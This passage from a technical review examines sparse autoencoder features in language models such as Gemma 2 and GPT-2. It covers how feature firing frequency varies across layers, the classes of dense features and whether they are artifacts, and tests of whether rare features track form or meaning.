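
One way to try to avoid these problems is to run a single SAE on the activations of every layer. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) provides a test of how well that works by deriving conditions that the features of an optimal sparse dictionary must meet. These conditions imply that no feature should fire only when some other feature is also firing, because splitting the two into features that never fire together could lower the loss.

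Dorrell tested an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using that same layer and the kind of text the SAE was trained on. He found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active features, or about 14 million pairs. When he ran the same SAE on other layers, he found violations, and there were more of them the farther the layer was from layer 8.

Dorrell's violation counts do not measure how often features fire, but a parallel experiment with unfamiliar text shows how violations and firing frequency can be connected. On French Wikipedia, a normally rare feature for French loanwords fired widely, including every time a certain grammatical feature fired. Moving to another layer could have a similar effect for a simpler reason. The average activation changes from $\mu$ to some $\mu'$, while the encoder row $w$, offset and threshold stay the same. The feature's raw score then shifts by $w \cdot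 (\mu' - \mu)$ on every token. A large enough shift would make a feature that fires occasionally fire all the time or never. The violation counts are compatible with this explanation but do not demonstrate it.

Each layer needs its own SAE, so comparing two layers means comparing two populations of features. Feature numbers do not correspond between SAEs, so feature 4,000 at layer 9 has no particular connection with feature 4,000 at layer 20.

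### Layer counts in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues made the most complete count of frequently firing features. They used the residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 features for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and calculated the share of features in each layer that fire on more than 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens.

In layers 0 to 4, the shares of features that fire more than 5% and 10% of the time spike, mostly because of features related to word class. Sun and colleagues attribute these spikes to chance variation in SAE training because the shares above 20% and 30% don't spike. This is plausible, but testing it would require training several SAEs per layer with different random seeds. Differences in L0 could also contribute, since a small change in how often a feature fires can move it across a nearby threshold.

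The shares are very stable at all four thresholds from layer 5 to layer 23, which is nearly three quarters of the model. Sun and colleagues do not report L0 layer by layer, so this is not a controlled comparison. A rise in L0 with depth could mask a real fall in frequency, but it would have to be about the right size to cancel the fall at all four thresholds, which seems unlikely.

The number of dense features rises in the last two layers. At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense features that promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter. These are 20% of the dense features at that layer, which implies about 105 in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Together, all the dense features at layer 25 account for more than ten active features on the average token. The letter features are dense only at the final layer, just before the model outputs a token, so at least part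 of the rise probably reflects the model's computation and not just the choice of SAE.

The count includes only the features that fire most often. With an L0 of 50, the average feature in such an SAE fires on 0.3% of tokens, and the lowest threshold is about 16 times that. Most features could therefore fire less often in deeper layers without changing these figures.

### The same number of dense features, in different directions

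The count could also stay stable even if the features themselves were completely different at each layer. Sun and colleagues checked this by comparing the subspaces spanned by the directions of dense features at different layers, this time using only features that fire on more than 20% of tokens.

They measured the overlap with principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. A median angle near 0° means the subspaces largely coincide, while one near 90° means they barely overlap.

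The layers formed three clusters. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ sharply from all earlier layers. The same clusters appeared with a threshold of 10%, though the overlap within them was weaker. Layers 5 to 9 lie between the first two clusters. The count of dense features is flat from layer 5 onwards, so the dense directions keep changing for several layers after their number has levelled off. Comparing frequency alone would not reveal the shift from tracking position to tracking content that Sun and colleagues describe in these features.

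A control measurement with 100 randomly chosen non-dense features per layer gave median angles near 90° for every pair of layers. This shows that low angles do not arise automatically, but not that dense features persist across layers more than rare ones do, because two random samples of 100 from about 16,000 features would share less than one feature on average, even if every feature existed at both layers.

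### Fewer features on slang at a deeper layer

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) present evidence in *A Universal Vibe?* that features become more specialized with depth. They studied informal language in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, using SAEs with about 131,000 features. They used English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words with both a slang and a literal sense, such as "sick" and "fire". They recorded which features fired on those words and ignored the rest of each sentence.

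At layer 9, 892 features fired on at least 5% of the slang tokens, compared with 169 at layer 20. Kialy and colleagues take this to suggest that the model represents informal language much more sparsely at the deeper layer, though they present it as a descriptive trend, not a claim about mechanism.

Most of the 892 are probably not slang features. The count includes only slang uses, so features that fire on nearly everything also qualify, as can features that recognize a single common word. The most frequent Hebrew slang word accounts for 26.6% of the 1,776 Hebrew slang instances, or about 9% of all 5,256 slang tokens even if it is always a single token. Part of the drop may come from features for individual words that are active at layer 9 but not at layer 20.

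From layer 9 to layer 20, the features that best separate slang from literal uses do not become rarer, but fewer other features are active on the same words. Kialy and colleagues identified a shared core of features that ranked among the 100 best in all three languages, nine at layer 9 and ten at layer 20. At both layers, the top two fire on slang about 32 to 34 percentage points more often than on literal uses, averaged over the languages.

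The comparison uses raw counts without adjusting for L0. At layer 9, 892 features each fire on at least 5% of slang tokens, so at least 45 features are active per slang token on average. At layer 20, only 169 features fire that often, which gives a minimum of about eight. If feature frequencies on these tokens are roughly log-normal, the whole drop could be explained by an L0 that is 2 to 3.5 times as high at layer 9 as at layer 20, depending on the width of the distribution.

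Another of their observations avoids this problem. Slang uses activate more features than literal uses of the same words at layer 9, but fewer at layer 20. Both kinds of use go through the same SAE within each layer, so its L0 setting affects both. This is better evidence that something changes with depth, but it only compares slang with literal language and doesn't show how often features fire in general.

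Kialy and colleagues also looked at layer 31, found hardly any features that met the 5% minimum, and left the layer out. That count is suspiciously low, even after the drop from 892 to 169. An SAE normally has dozens of features active on a token, and when a small set of words recurs thousands of times, many of those features should reach 5%. Kialy and colleagues suggest that late layers compress their representations towards predicting the next token. A very low L0, or an SAE that fits these words badly, would produce the same result.

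### Coverage in GPT-2 small

*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, an exploratory study of GPT-2 small, reports a smaller fall, with the "coverage" of the most frequent features declining from about 98% at layer 6 to about 87% at layer 11, the last layer. This is weak evidence, because the web forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that relies heavily on language models.

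Coverage here is the share of texts in which a feature fires at least once, regardless of how many tokens it fires on. The 70 texts are synthetic, with ten in each of seven categories such as Python code, web addresses and formal prose. The decline in coverage is therefore about eight texts, from 69 to 61.

If firings were independent, this decline would mean that token-level frequency nearly halved, but stronger clustering at layer 11 could produce the same decline with no change in frequency. The result also covers only the few highest-ranked features, and the study does not adjust for L0.

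The same study reports that deeper layers have stronger specialists for most of its seven text categories, although every layer it examined had at least one specialist for each category. However, the scores counted only activations above 5. The highest activation in the data rose from about 13 at layer 6 to about 37 at layer 11, so this cut-off is much stricter at layer 6. Deeper features could score better just because their activations are larger.

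### Does frequency fall with depth?

| Source | Layers | What it counts | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | All 26 of Gemma 2 2B | Share of features above 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens | Flat from layer 5 to 23, then a rise |
| Kialy and colleagues | 9 and 20 of Gemma 2 9B | Features that fire on at least 5% of slang tokens | From 892 to 169 |
| *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* | 6, 8, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small | Share of 70 texts in which the top features fire | From about 98% to 87% |

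None of the three studies keeps L0 the same across layers. A steady fall in frequency from early to late layers still looks unlikely, because the only count that covers a whole model on general text shows a long plateau and then a rise. The studies that report a fall measure something narrower.

The two Gemma results could both be true. Layers 9 and 20 of the 9B model are about a fifth and a half of the way through, which corresponds to roughly layers 6 and 12 of the 2B model, and both of those are on the plateau. The number of features that fire often on general text could stay the same with depth while fewer features respond to any one narrow kind of text. Features would then become more specialized, with different texts activating more distinct sets of them, without a fall in average frequency.

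The claim could still hold for the median feature, which none of these studies tracks across layers. Llama Scope is well suited to testing this because width and L0 match at all 32 layers. Someone would need to count how often each feature fires on one corpus, plot the full histogram for each layer, and report dead features separately. Repeating the count on Gemma Scope 2 would show whether the rise in the last layers also occurs in Gemma 3.

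## Features that fire on a large share of tokens

The claim that frequent features track form and rare ones track content is only partly right for dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some dense features track position, word class or punctuation, mainly in early layers. Others track the current topic of a passage, regulate how confident the model's prediction is, or promote next tokens that start with a certain letter. Many remain unexplained.

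### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers usually find out what a feature does by reading the texts on which it is most active. This works much better for rare features than for dense ones. In a sample of 100 million tokens, a feature with a frequency of 0.01% fires 10,000 times, so its 20 strongest examples make up 1 in 500 of its firings. A feature that fires on 30% of tokens fires 30 million times, so its 20 strongest examples make up less than 1 in a million. Those examples may well be outliers, as with the dense GPT-2 feature whose large activations all fall on the first token of a context.

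The examples that activate a feature most strongly also depend on the corpus, even for features that are not dense. In its April 2025 notes, Anthropic describes a feature whose top examples in a public dataset seemed to be about making bombs. When the researchers wrote their own prompts, a username containing the letters "bomb" activated the feature more strongly than any example in the dataset.

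For a dense feature, it is more useful to ask what changes along its direction across all tokens. Sun and colleagues did this by comparing features with known properties of the text, such as the distance from the last period. Where that failed, they looked at which next tokens a feature's decoder direction promotes, or intervened on the feature and observed how the output changed.

### Opposite pairs

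Most dense features have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measure this with a pair score. Write $e_i$ for the encoder row of feature $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder direction. The score is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If another feature has a cosine similarity of −0.95 with feature $i$ in both the encoder and the decoder, the score is the product of the two, about 0.9. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, since both similarities would be close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found that scores near 1 came only from opposites. Most dense features score above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for GPT-2 small as well as Gemma 2 2B.

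The features probably come in pairs because feature activations cannot be negative. Suppose the model stores a quantity $z$ along a direction $v$, and $z$ can be positive or negative. A feature pointing along $v$ can only represent the positive values, so the SAE needs a second feature pointing along $-v$ for the negative ones. The two should never fire on the same token. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports this for most features of this kind.

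This also explains these high frequencies. If $z$ follows a normal distribution around zero, and the SAE's threshold removes values within half a standard deviation of zero, each feature in the pair fires on about 31% of tokens, and one or the other fires on about 62%. The pair is active this often because the quantity nearly always has a meaningful value, whereas a rare feature's concept is absent from most text.

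Anyone interpreting a dense feature should also look at its partner. For example, one feature may fire early in a document and the other late, and describing only one would miss that both belong to a single scale.

### Six classes and their tests

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
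|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last period, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4, or below −0.4 |
| Meaningful word | How well word class predicts whether the feature fires (AUC) | Above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go in the intended direction | Above 75% |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder row that lies in the ten directions with the least effect on next-token scores | Above 20% |
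| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction in which activations vary most | Above 0.75 |

They chose the cut-offs as reasonable values for an overview and do not expect the tests to be perfect. A few features pass two tests, most often those for sentence and paragraph position, and each goes in the class whose test they trust more.

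The six classes together explain less than half of the dense features. The researchers suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features and do not correspond to any dense signal in the model.

### Position and word class

To find position features, Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model. For each dense feature, they projected the residual stream onto the feature's decoder direction. Unlike the feature's activation, this projection keeps the values that the SAE's threshold would set to zero. They then computed the rank correlation between the projection and each of the three distances. A rank correlation is 1 if the two quantities always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

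The features that passed stood out clearly from the rest. Those that track position within a sentence or paragraph are common only before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. It makes sense that these features are dense, because every token has a position and position is always relevant to the prediction. For example, predicting a period requires information about roughly how far into the sentence the text is.

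The distances are proxies for what the features track, and sometimes poor ones. One feature at layer 5 is active at the start of paragraphs, but it did not respond when Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines into the text. It seems to track where new paragraphs begin rather than where lines break. Periods and newlines also tend to occur together, so a feature that correlates with one usually correlates with the other, and the test does not always distinguish sentence features from paragraph features.

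For word class, they used 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a grammatical tag. The tag serves as a yes-or-no prediction of whether the feature fires, and the AUC rates that prediction. With a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is the average of two shares:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{in class} \mid \text{fires}) + P(\text{not in class} \mid \text{does not fire})\big]$$

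Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect prediction gives 1. Single parts of speech, such as verbs, predicted firing poorly. Sun and colleagues then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one group of "meaningful words", which gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers.

That fit is decent but loose. If both shares are 80%, one in five firings still falls on another kind of token. The exceptions also do not look random. At layer 2, one feature fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while its opposite partner fires on function words such as "the" and "in", but also on proper nouns, which the test counts as meaningful. The model's distinction probably differs somewhat from the grammatical one.

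### Features that change their meaning with the context

Some dense features in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and position does not explain this pattern. Sun and colleagues examined a pair at layer 12, features 7541 and 2009. In one text, 7541 fired on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. The division within each text was clear, but 7541's two topics, casinos and healthcare, had no obvious link.

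They propose that such a pair works like a register, a storage slot that holds whichever of the text's main ideas is currently active. If so, the direction has no fixed meaning, and what it stands for depends on the text. They tested this by steering:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt of at least 400 tokens of ordinary text and collected the phrases on which each feature of the pair had fired for at least five tokens in a row.
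2. The model continued the text without steering. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the continuation was more like the first feature's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
3. They removed whatever the residual stream contained along the pair's directions, added one feature's direction at twice the strength it had reached earlier in the prompt, and let the model continue again. They did the same with the other feature.
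4. They counted how often the verdict flipped compared with the unsteered text, and what share of the flips went in the intended direction.

If steering only disturbed the model at random, about half of the flips would go the right way. The share was 76.5% for features 14906 and 14599 at layer 12, and 81.5% for a pair at layer 13. One feature in the layer 13 pair had fired on children's mental health in one text and on a restaurant chain's promotions in another.

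Sun and colleagues then had the judge compare the continuations with phrases on which the same features had fired in other texts. The table gives the share of unclear verdicts for the 11 pairs that did best in the flip test.

| | Phrases from the same text | Phrases from other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share of unclear verdicts | 2.4% | 53.1% |
| Average over the 11 pairs | about 4% | about 69% |
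| Highest share of unclear verdicts | 5.1% | 79.8% |

If a feature has a fixed meaning, phrases from other texts should help nearly as much as phrases from the same text. For example, a Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on passages about the bridge in any text. So the results fit the register hypothesis well.

The unclear verdicts do not prove that the direction lacks a fixed meaning. It could encode an abstract property that is hard to put into words, such as the difference between background information and current events. If two passages of one text differed in that property, steering would bring back the matching passage. A judge who sees phrases from unrelated texts might miss what they have in common. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Running the same test on ordinary rare features would show how many unclear verdicts a feature with a known, fixed meaning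 produces.

### What automatic labels miss

A language model usually labels SAE features by reading examples and writing a description. For context-binding features, the description depends on how the examples are chosen. Sun and colleagues had Gemini describe feature 7541 from five examples at a time. When all five came from the same text, Gemini gave specific descriptions, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet for one text and trauma and children's mental health for another. These were misleading because each was accurate only for a single text. When the five came from different texts, the descriptions, such as references to an action or event, were vague enough to fit almost any feature.

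In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's feature and steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and found activation behavior that did not fit the standard account. They point out that automatic labels are based only on the texts where a feature fires, not on its effect on the model, and ask whether a label could hide an abnormal activation pattern.

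Very high frequencies make this easy to see. Suppose a feature carries the label "climate change" but fires on 95% of tokens, while the topic accounts for 0.1% of the corpus. Even if the feature fires on every token about climate change, these make up only about 0.1% of its firings:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.95} \approx 0.1\%$$

The label might describe the strongest examples accurately, but it would be wrong about nearly everything else.

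Ronge and colleagues adopt a reasonable definition under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active whenever the concept appears and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output. A feature that fires on almost every token meets the first condition for climate change, but also for cooking and tax law. The first condition should therefore also require the feature to be mostly inactive when the concept is absent. Checking a feature's activation frequency alongside its label takes seconds and catches the worst cases.

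### Features that act on the output

In the last layer, many dense features relate more to the model's prediction than to the text it has read. The alphabet features are the clearest cases. To find the tokens that each feature promotes and suppresses most, Sun and colleagues multiplied its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. For one feature that fires on 16% of tokens, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens start with R.

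At layer 25, 114 features pass the alphabet test, but only 21 of them are dense. The others tend to have narrower targets. For example, one that affects tokens beginning with "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens, while several of the single-letter features fire on 13% to 16%. These features have similar functions even though their frequencies differ by a factor of more than twenty, so frequency here reflects how broad a feature's target is and is a poor guide to its kind of function.

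Nullspace features are harder to recognize because their examples and promoted tokens reveal very little. They lie largely in directions that barely affect the output of $W_U$. For 99.6% of the features at layer 25, less than 20% of the encoder row lies in the ten directions that affect this output least. Three quarters of the remaining 0.4% are dense, and these dense features make up 40% of all dense features at the layer.

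It seems odd for a model to spend so much of its vector on directions that hardly affect the next-token scores. The explanation lies in a normalization step, which divides the final vector by its size before $W_U$ is applied. Split the final vector into a part $u$ that matters for the scores and a perpendicular part $n$ that $W_U$ ignores. Leaving out constants, the scores are

$$\text{scores} \propto \frac{W_U\,u}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2 + \|n\|^2}}$$

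A larger $n$ shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which makes the probabilities more even and the prediction less confident. If $n$ grows from zero to the size of $u$, the scores fall to about 71% of what they were, and a token that was 7.4 times as likely as another becomes only about 4.1 times as likely. A feature along $n$ can therefore raise the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities without favoring any particular token.

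Sun and colleagues tested this on 10,000 tokens of web text. They removed the information along individual nullspace features and compared the change in entropy with the change for 50 random features. Some nullspace features had a much larger effect, and feature 14325 stood out from the rest. Removing it and its partner lowered the entropy, as the formula predicts. Most of the effect disappeared when they kept the normalization factor fixed during the intervention, which is good evidence that the pair works through the normalization. But other nullspace features barely changed the entropy, so being a nullspace feature is not enough to make a feature an entropy regulator.

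The last class consists of features aligned with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. One pair of features pointing in opposite directions consistently covers this component. The other dense features lie mostly outside the top five components, so most dense features do not simply reconstruct the few directions with the most variance. Making the SAE wider or changing its L0 did not remove the pair or add many more like it. Sun and colleagues could not say what these features represent.

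### Few features, many firings

Dense features are a tiny part of the dictionary, under 0.06% in the SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, but they make up a far larger share of the features active on an average token. If 100 features each fire on at least 10% of tokens, an average token has at least ten of them active. In an SAE with an L0 of 50, that is at least a fifth of all active features.

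The difference matters when judging an SAE, because interpretability ratings of a random sample of features can miss it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 405 randomly chosen features from 81 SAEs and found the three designs similarly interpretable. If at most 0.06% of features are dense, a sample that size would contain at most about 0.24 dense features on average. The raters probably never saw one, so their ratings don't measure how interpretable dense features are.

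In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested weighting each feature's interpretability score $a_i$ by its frequency $p_i$:

$$\bar{a} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,a_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Weighting each feature's score by how often it fires gives the average score of the features active on a token, whereas the ordinary average counts every feature in the dictionary equally. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 features, of which an average of 100 are active on each token (an L0 of 100). If 78 dense features each fire on 20% of tokens and score zero, while all the others score 0.8, the ordinary average is still 0.80. The weighted average is only 0.68, because nearly 16 of the 100 active features are dense.

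Smith and colleagues describe a more extreme, hypothetical SAE in which a small group of features does all the reconstruction and each of the others detects one particular pair of adjacent tokens. Nearly every feature would be easy to explain, but the SAE would be useless for understanding the model.

### The case that dense features are artifacts

Researchers have often dismissed dense features as noise. One reason for suspicion is that these features are harder to explain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report lower interpretability for the dense features of JumpReLU SAEs, though it improves in sparser SAEs. Smith and colleagues found that interpretability falls as frequency rises, at every level of sparsity they tried. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in Gemma 3 1B, but there the more frequent features are only slightly less interpretable.

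The scoring methods probably exaggerate the gap. McDougall and colleagues give a language model a description of a feature and ask it to sort passages by whether the feature fires in them. If a feature fired independently on 30% of tokens, virtually every 100-token passage would contain at least one firing. Real firings cluster, so passages without any do occur, but they are unusual. Descriptions based on passages are also bad at capturing a feature like position in the document, because a passage does not show how much text came before it.

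The number of dense features also depends on the SAE's design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with Gated SAEs, an earlier design that uses an L1 penalty and computes whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires. They counted firings over about 10 million tokens of text at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. The TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more features that fired on over 10% of tokens, although the sparsest of them had almost none. At a threshold of 1%, the Gated SAEs often had as many frequent features as the other two, or more. This variation between SAEs suggests that dense features don't simply reflect the language model.

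The sparsity penalty partly explains why SAEs learn dense features. A penalty on L0 depends only on the sum of all frequencies, so one feature that fires on 50% of tokens adds exactly as much to the penalty as 500 features that fire on 0.1% each. The SAE can therefore learn dense features when they reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset the penalty.

### Training dense features away

Smith and colleagues changed the penalty so that high frequencies cost extra. Their version adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency, and it has the form

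$$S = \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $p_0$ at 10%, a feature that fires on 0.15% of tokens costs only 1.5% more than before, while one that fires on 50% costs six times as much. They decided against penalizing the square alone, because that would also have discouraged very low frequencies and squeezed the whole distribution towards its average.

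They trained SAEs with a width of 131,000 on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated features that fired on more than 10% of tokens and left the rest of the frequency histogram nearly unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had earlier suggested that removing dense features might eliminate the advantage of JumpReLU SAEs over Gated SAEs, but that did not happen in this experiment.

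The unweighted average interpretability score showed no clear pattern across SAE designs. When features were weighted by how often they fire, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, but Gated SAEs seemed to be best at low L0. At high L0, the new SAEs became more interpretable as L0 rose, while the other designs became less interpretable. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference.

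A worse problem is that the penalty can be satisfied by splitting a feature up. Take the feature that fires on 50% of tokens, still with $p_0$ at 10%, and divide its firings among ten features that fire on 5% each:

| | Contribution to L0 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at 50% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ten features at 5% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The penalty falls to a quarter even if the ten new features are no easier to understand than the old one. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that dense features might be the axes of a signal that really is dense. Splitting them would then improve the interpretability scores but make the SAE less faithful to the model. The researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible and that they had released the method as an idea for others to try. They had not tested whether the method helps with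 steering.

Google nevertheless used a related penalty for its next public collection, Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues combined it with a penalty that holds L0 near a target, and with an aggressive setting they eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens, as measured on about 50 million tokens. Gemma Scope 2 is therefore unsuitable for testing whether dense features become more common in Gemma 3's last layers, as they do in Gemma 2's, because the training would leave few or no features above 10% at any layer.

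### The case that they reflect the model

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which Sun and colleagues changed the activations but kept the SAE design the same. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace spanned by the decoder directions of its dense features. They then erased that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. As a control, they trained a third SAE after erasing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features.

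The second SAE developed hardly any dense features, although it should have developed a new set if TopK training produced them regardless of the input. The third developed about as many as usual. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 features. Training for longer did not remove dense features either, since their number settled within about 100,000 steps and stayed stable.

This shows that the dense features come from something in the activations, but not that the language model uses all of it or that each dense feature has its own meaning. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different individual features within it, which is evidence against each feature having its own meaning.

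Sun and colleagues offer an explanation for this. If two signals are present on almost every token, the SAE needs two active features to describe them, whether each feature matches one signal or both are mixtures, so the sparsity penalty doesn't favor the clean version. It does favor the clean version when the signals rarely occur together, because mixed features would both have to be active on tokens where one clean feature would be enough. Sparsity can therefore determine the direction of a rare feature much more precisely than that of a dense one. The features that correlate with both sentence and paragraph position may be mixtures of this kind.

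In a preliminary Anthropic note, Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the ten features that fire most often among the 30 million in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts MLP outputs at several layers. They found plausible interpretations for six, including features for newlines, commas, content words and places where a sentence or clause might end.

The researchers were surprised that features firing on a large share of tokens survived, since a dictionary of that size has plenty of room to split them into narrower ones. They therefore suspect that the other four features also have some role. This is reasonable but speculative, because ten features are a small sample and a plausible reading of examples is weaker evidence than an intervention.

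They found no opposite pairs. Even the two features whose meanings were closest to complementary, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This is compatible with the SAE results because an SAE reconstructs a vector, and two opposite features are a convenient way to cover both sides of a scale, while a transcoder predicts what a computation adds, and opposite inputs need not lead to opposite outputs.

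The two sides of the dispute are largely compatible. The retraining experiment is good evidence that some of the signal in the model is dense, while the comparison of designs shows that the training method affects how an SAE divides that signal among its features. It is therefore wrong to dismiss all dense features as noise, or to assume that any particular one corresponds to a single variable in the model.

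### Which dense features are about formatting

Anthropic's newline and comma features are the clear examples of features that track form in the strict sense of layout and punctuation. Features for the ends of clauses, content words and position in a sentence track form in a wider sense, which includes grammar and structure. Sun and colleagues found features of this second kind mainly in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, except for those that track position in the whole text.

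Dense features in the last layer are poorly described as tracking the form of the text. At layer 25, 40% of them are nullspace features, which have no visible connection with form. Another 20% are alphabet features, which concern the spelling of the next token. In the middle layers, the context-binding features are closer to content than to form.

A feature that seems to track formatting may not do so. The paragraph feature at layer 5 correlated with newlines but did not respond to the newlines that Sun and colleagues added. Any suspected formatting feature can be tested the same way, by changing the layout but not the words and checking whether the activations change.

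## Whether rare features carry specific meanings

Rare features don't always track content, contrary to the other half of the claim. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 is too narrow to respond to every noun or every comma, but it can respond to a spelling as easily as to a subject. In a blind test of randomly chosen features, most of which must have been rare, fewer than one in five represented a high-level concept.

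### Frequency and meaning are separate scales

The common summary merges two scales. One is how often a feature fires. The other is what it responds to, which can be the form of the text (spelling, punctuation, word class, layout) or its meaning (a topic, a person, a step in an argument). All four combinations exist:

| | Responds to form | Responds to meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Word-class features in early layers of Gemma 2 2B, above 10% of tokens | Context-binding features in its middle layers, above 10% of tokens |
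| Rare | A feature for the word "triangle" in GPT-2 small, about 0.009% of tokens | The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, probably below 0.0025% of tokens |

The "triangle" feature comes from *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of features that fire on a single word. It lists eight examples with a "sparsity" of 0.009% to 0.024%, an undefined figure that is presumably the share of tokens on which the feature fires. A detector for an uncommon punctuation mark would belong in the same cell, since it could fire no more often than the mark occurs.

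Templeton and colleagues don't report how often the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires, but their other figures suggest a rough ceiling. Their SAE has about 12 million live features, and fewer than 300 are active on an average token. The average live feature therefore fires on fewer than one token in 40,000, and a feature for one bridge probably fires even less often.

It is not always clear whether a feature responds to a word's form or its meaning. Cho and colleagues list a feature for the word "Parks" that also fires on "parking" and "Recreation". "Parking" looks similar but means something else, while "Recreation" looks nothing like "Parks" but often follows it in the names of city departments.

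### Testing whether a feature tracks form or meaning

The texts that activate a feature most strongly often don't show whether it responds to a topic or to a particular word. For example, they might all be about volcanoes and all contain the word "lava". Researchers can find out by writing texts that change one and keep the other.

A feature that tracks meaning should still fire when a text is paraphrased, because a paraphrase changes the form but keeps the meaning. Translation is an extreme version of this test. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language.

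A text with matched form keeps the wording but changes the meaning, so a feature that tracks meaning should not fire on it. The code-error feature in the same model passes both tests. It fires on the misspelling "rihgt" in code but not in an English sentence. It also fires on a division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. Another feature fires on the function name "bar" if the function adds its inputs, but not if it multiplies them.

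*Beyond Token Scale* describes similar tests for features that seem to detect reasoning, such as backtracking. A text can describe backtracking without a cue word like "wait", as when someone finds a road blocked and tries another route. The cue word can also appear without backtracking, as in a request to wait by the entrance. For each SAE, the researchers picked the feature that best detected backtracking, set an activation threshold, and tested the feature on passages with the cue words removed.

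The chosen features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5% of these rewritten passages. A feature from a "Mean-Chunk" SAE, which encodes the average activation over a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens, detected 66%. The token-level features therefore relied heavily on wording, although they might still have responded weakly, below the cut-off. The test covered only one feature per SAE for each kind of reasoning, so other features may have detected the passages.

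### A blind test of 1,000 features

These tests take effort for each feature, so they suit a few promising candidates better than a whole dictionary. To estimate how common semantic features are, *Beyond Token Scale* sampled 1,000 features at random from each SAE. For each feature, a blinded judge examined ten passages on which it fired strongly, all from different documents outside the training data. The feature passed if at least six passages shared a stable concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, was enough to explain the firing.

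In a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features over a whole batch instead of on each token, 17.2% of the features passed, compared with 34.8% in the Mean-Chunk SAE. Both SAEs have 65,536 features, of which 128 are active per input on average, so the average feature fires on about 0.2% of inputs in both, although an input is a token in the BatchTopK SAE and a stretch of text in the Mean-Chunk SAE. The Mean-Chunk SAE has about twice the share of semantic features at the same average frequency.

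There is no breakdown of these results by frequency, but the BatchTopK figures allow a useful bound. The frequencies of all its features add up to 128, so at most 12,800 features can fire on more than 1% of tokens. The other 80.5% or more fire on 1% or less. Even if every feature that passed belonged to this rarer group, the pass rate within the group would be at most

$$\frac{17.2\%}{80.5\%} \approx 21\%$$

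or about 24% allowing for sampling error. If a frequency below 1% were a good sign of high-level meaning, far more of the dictionary would have passed.

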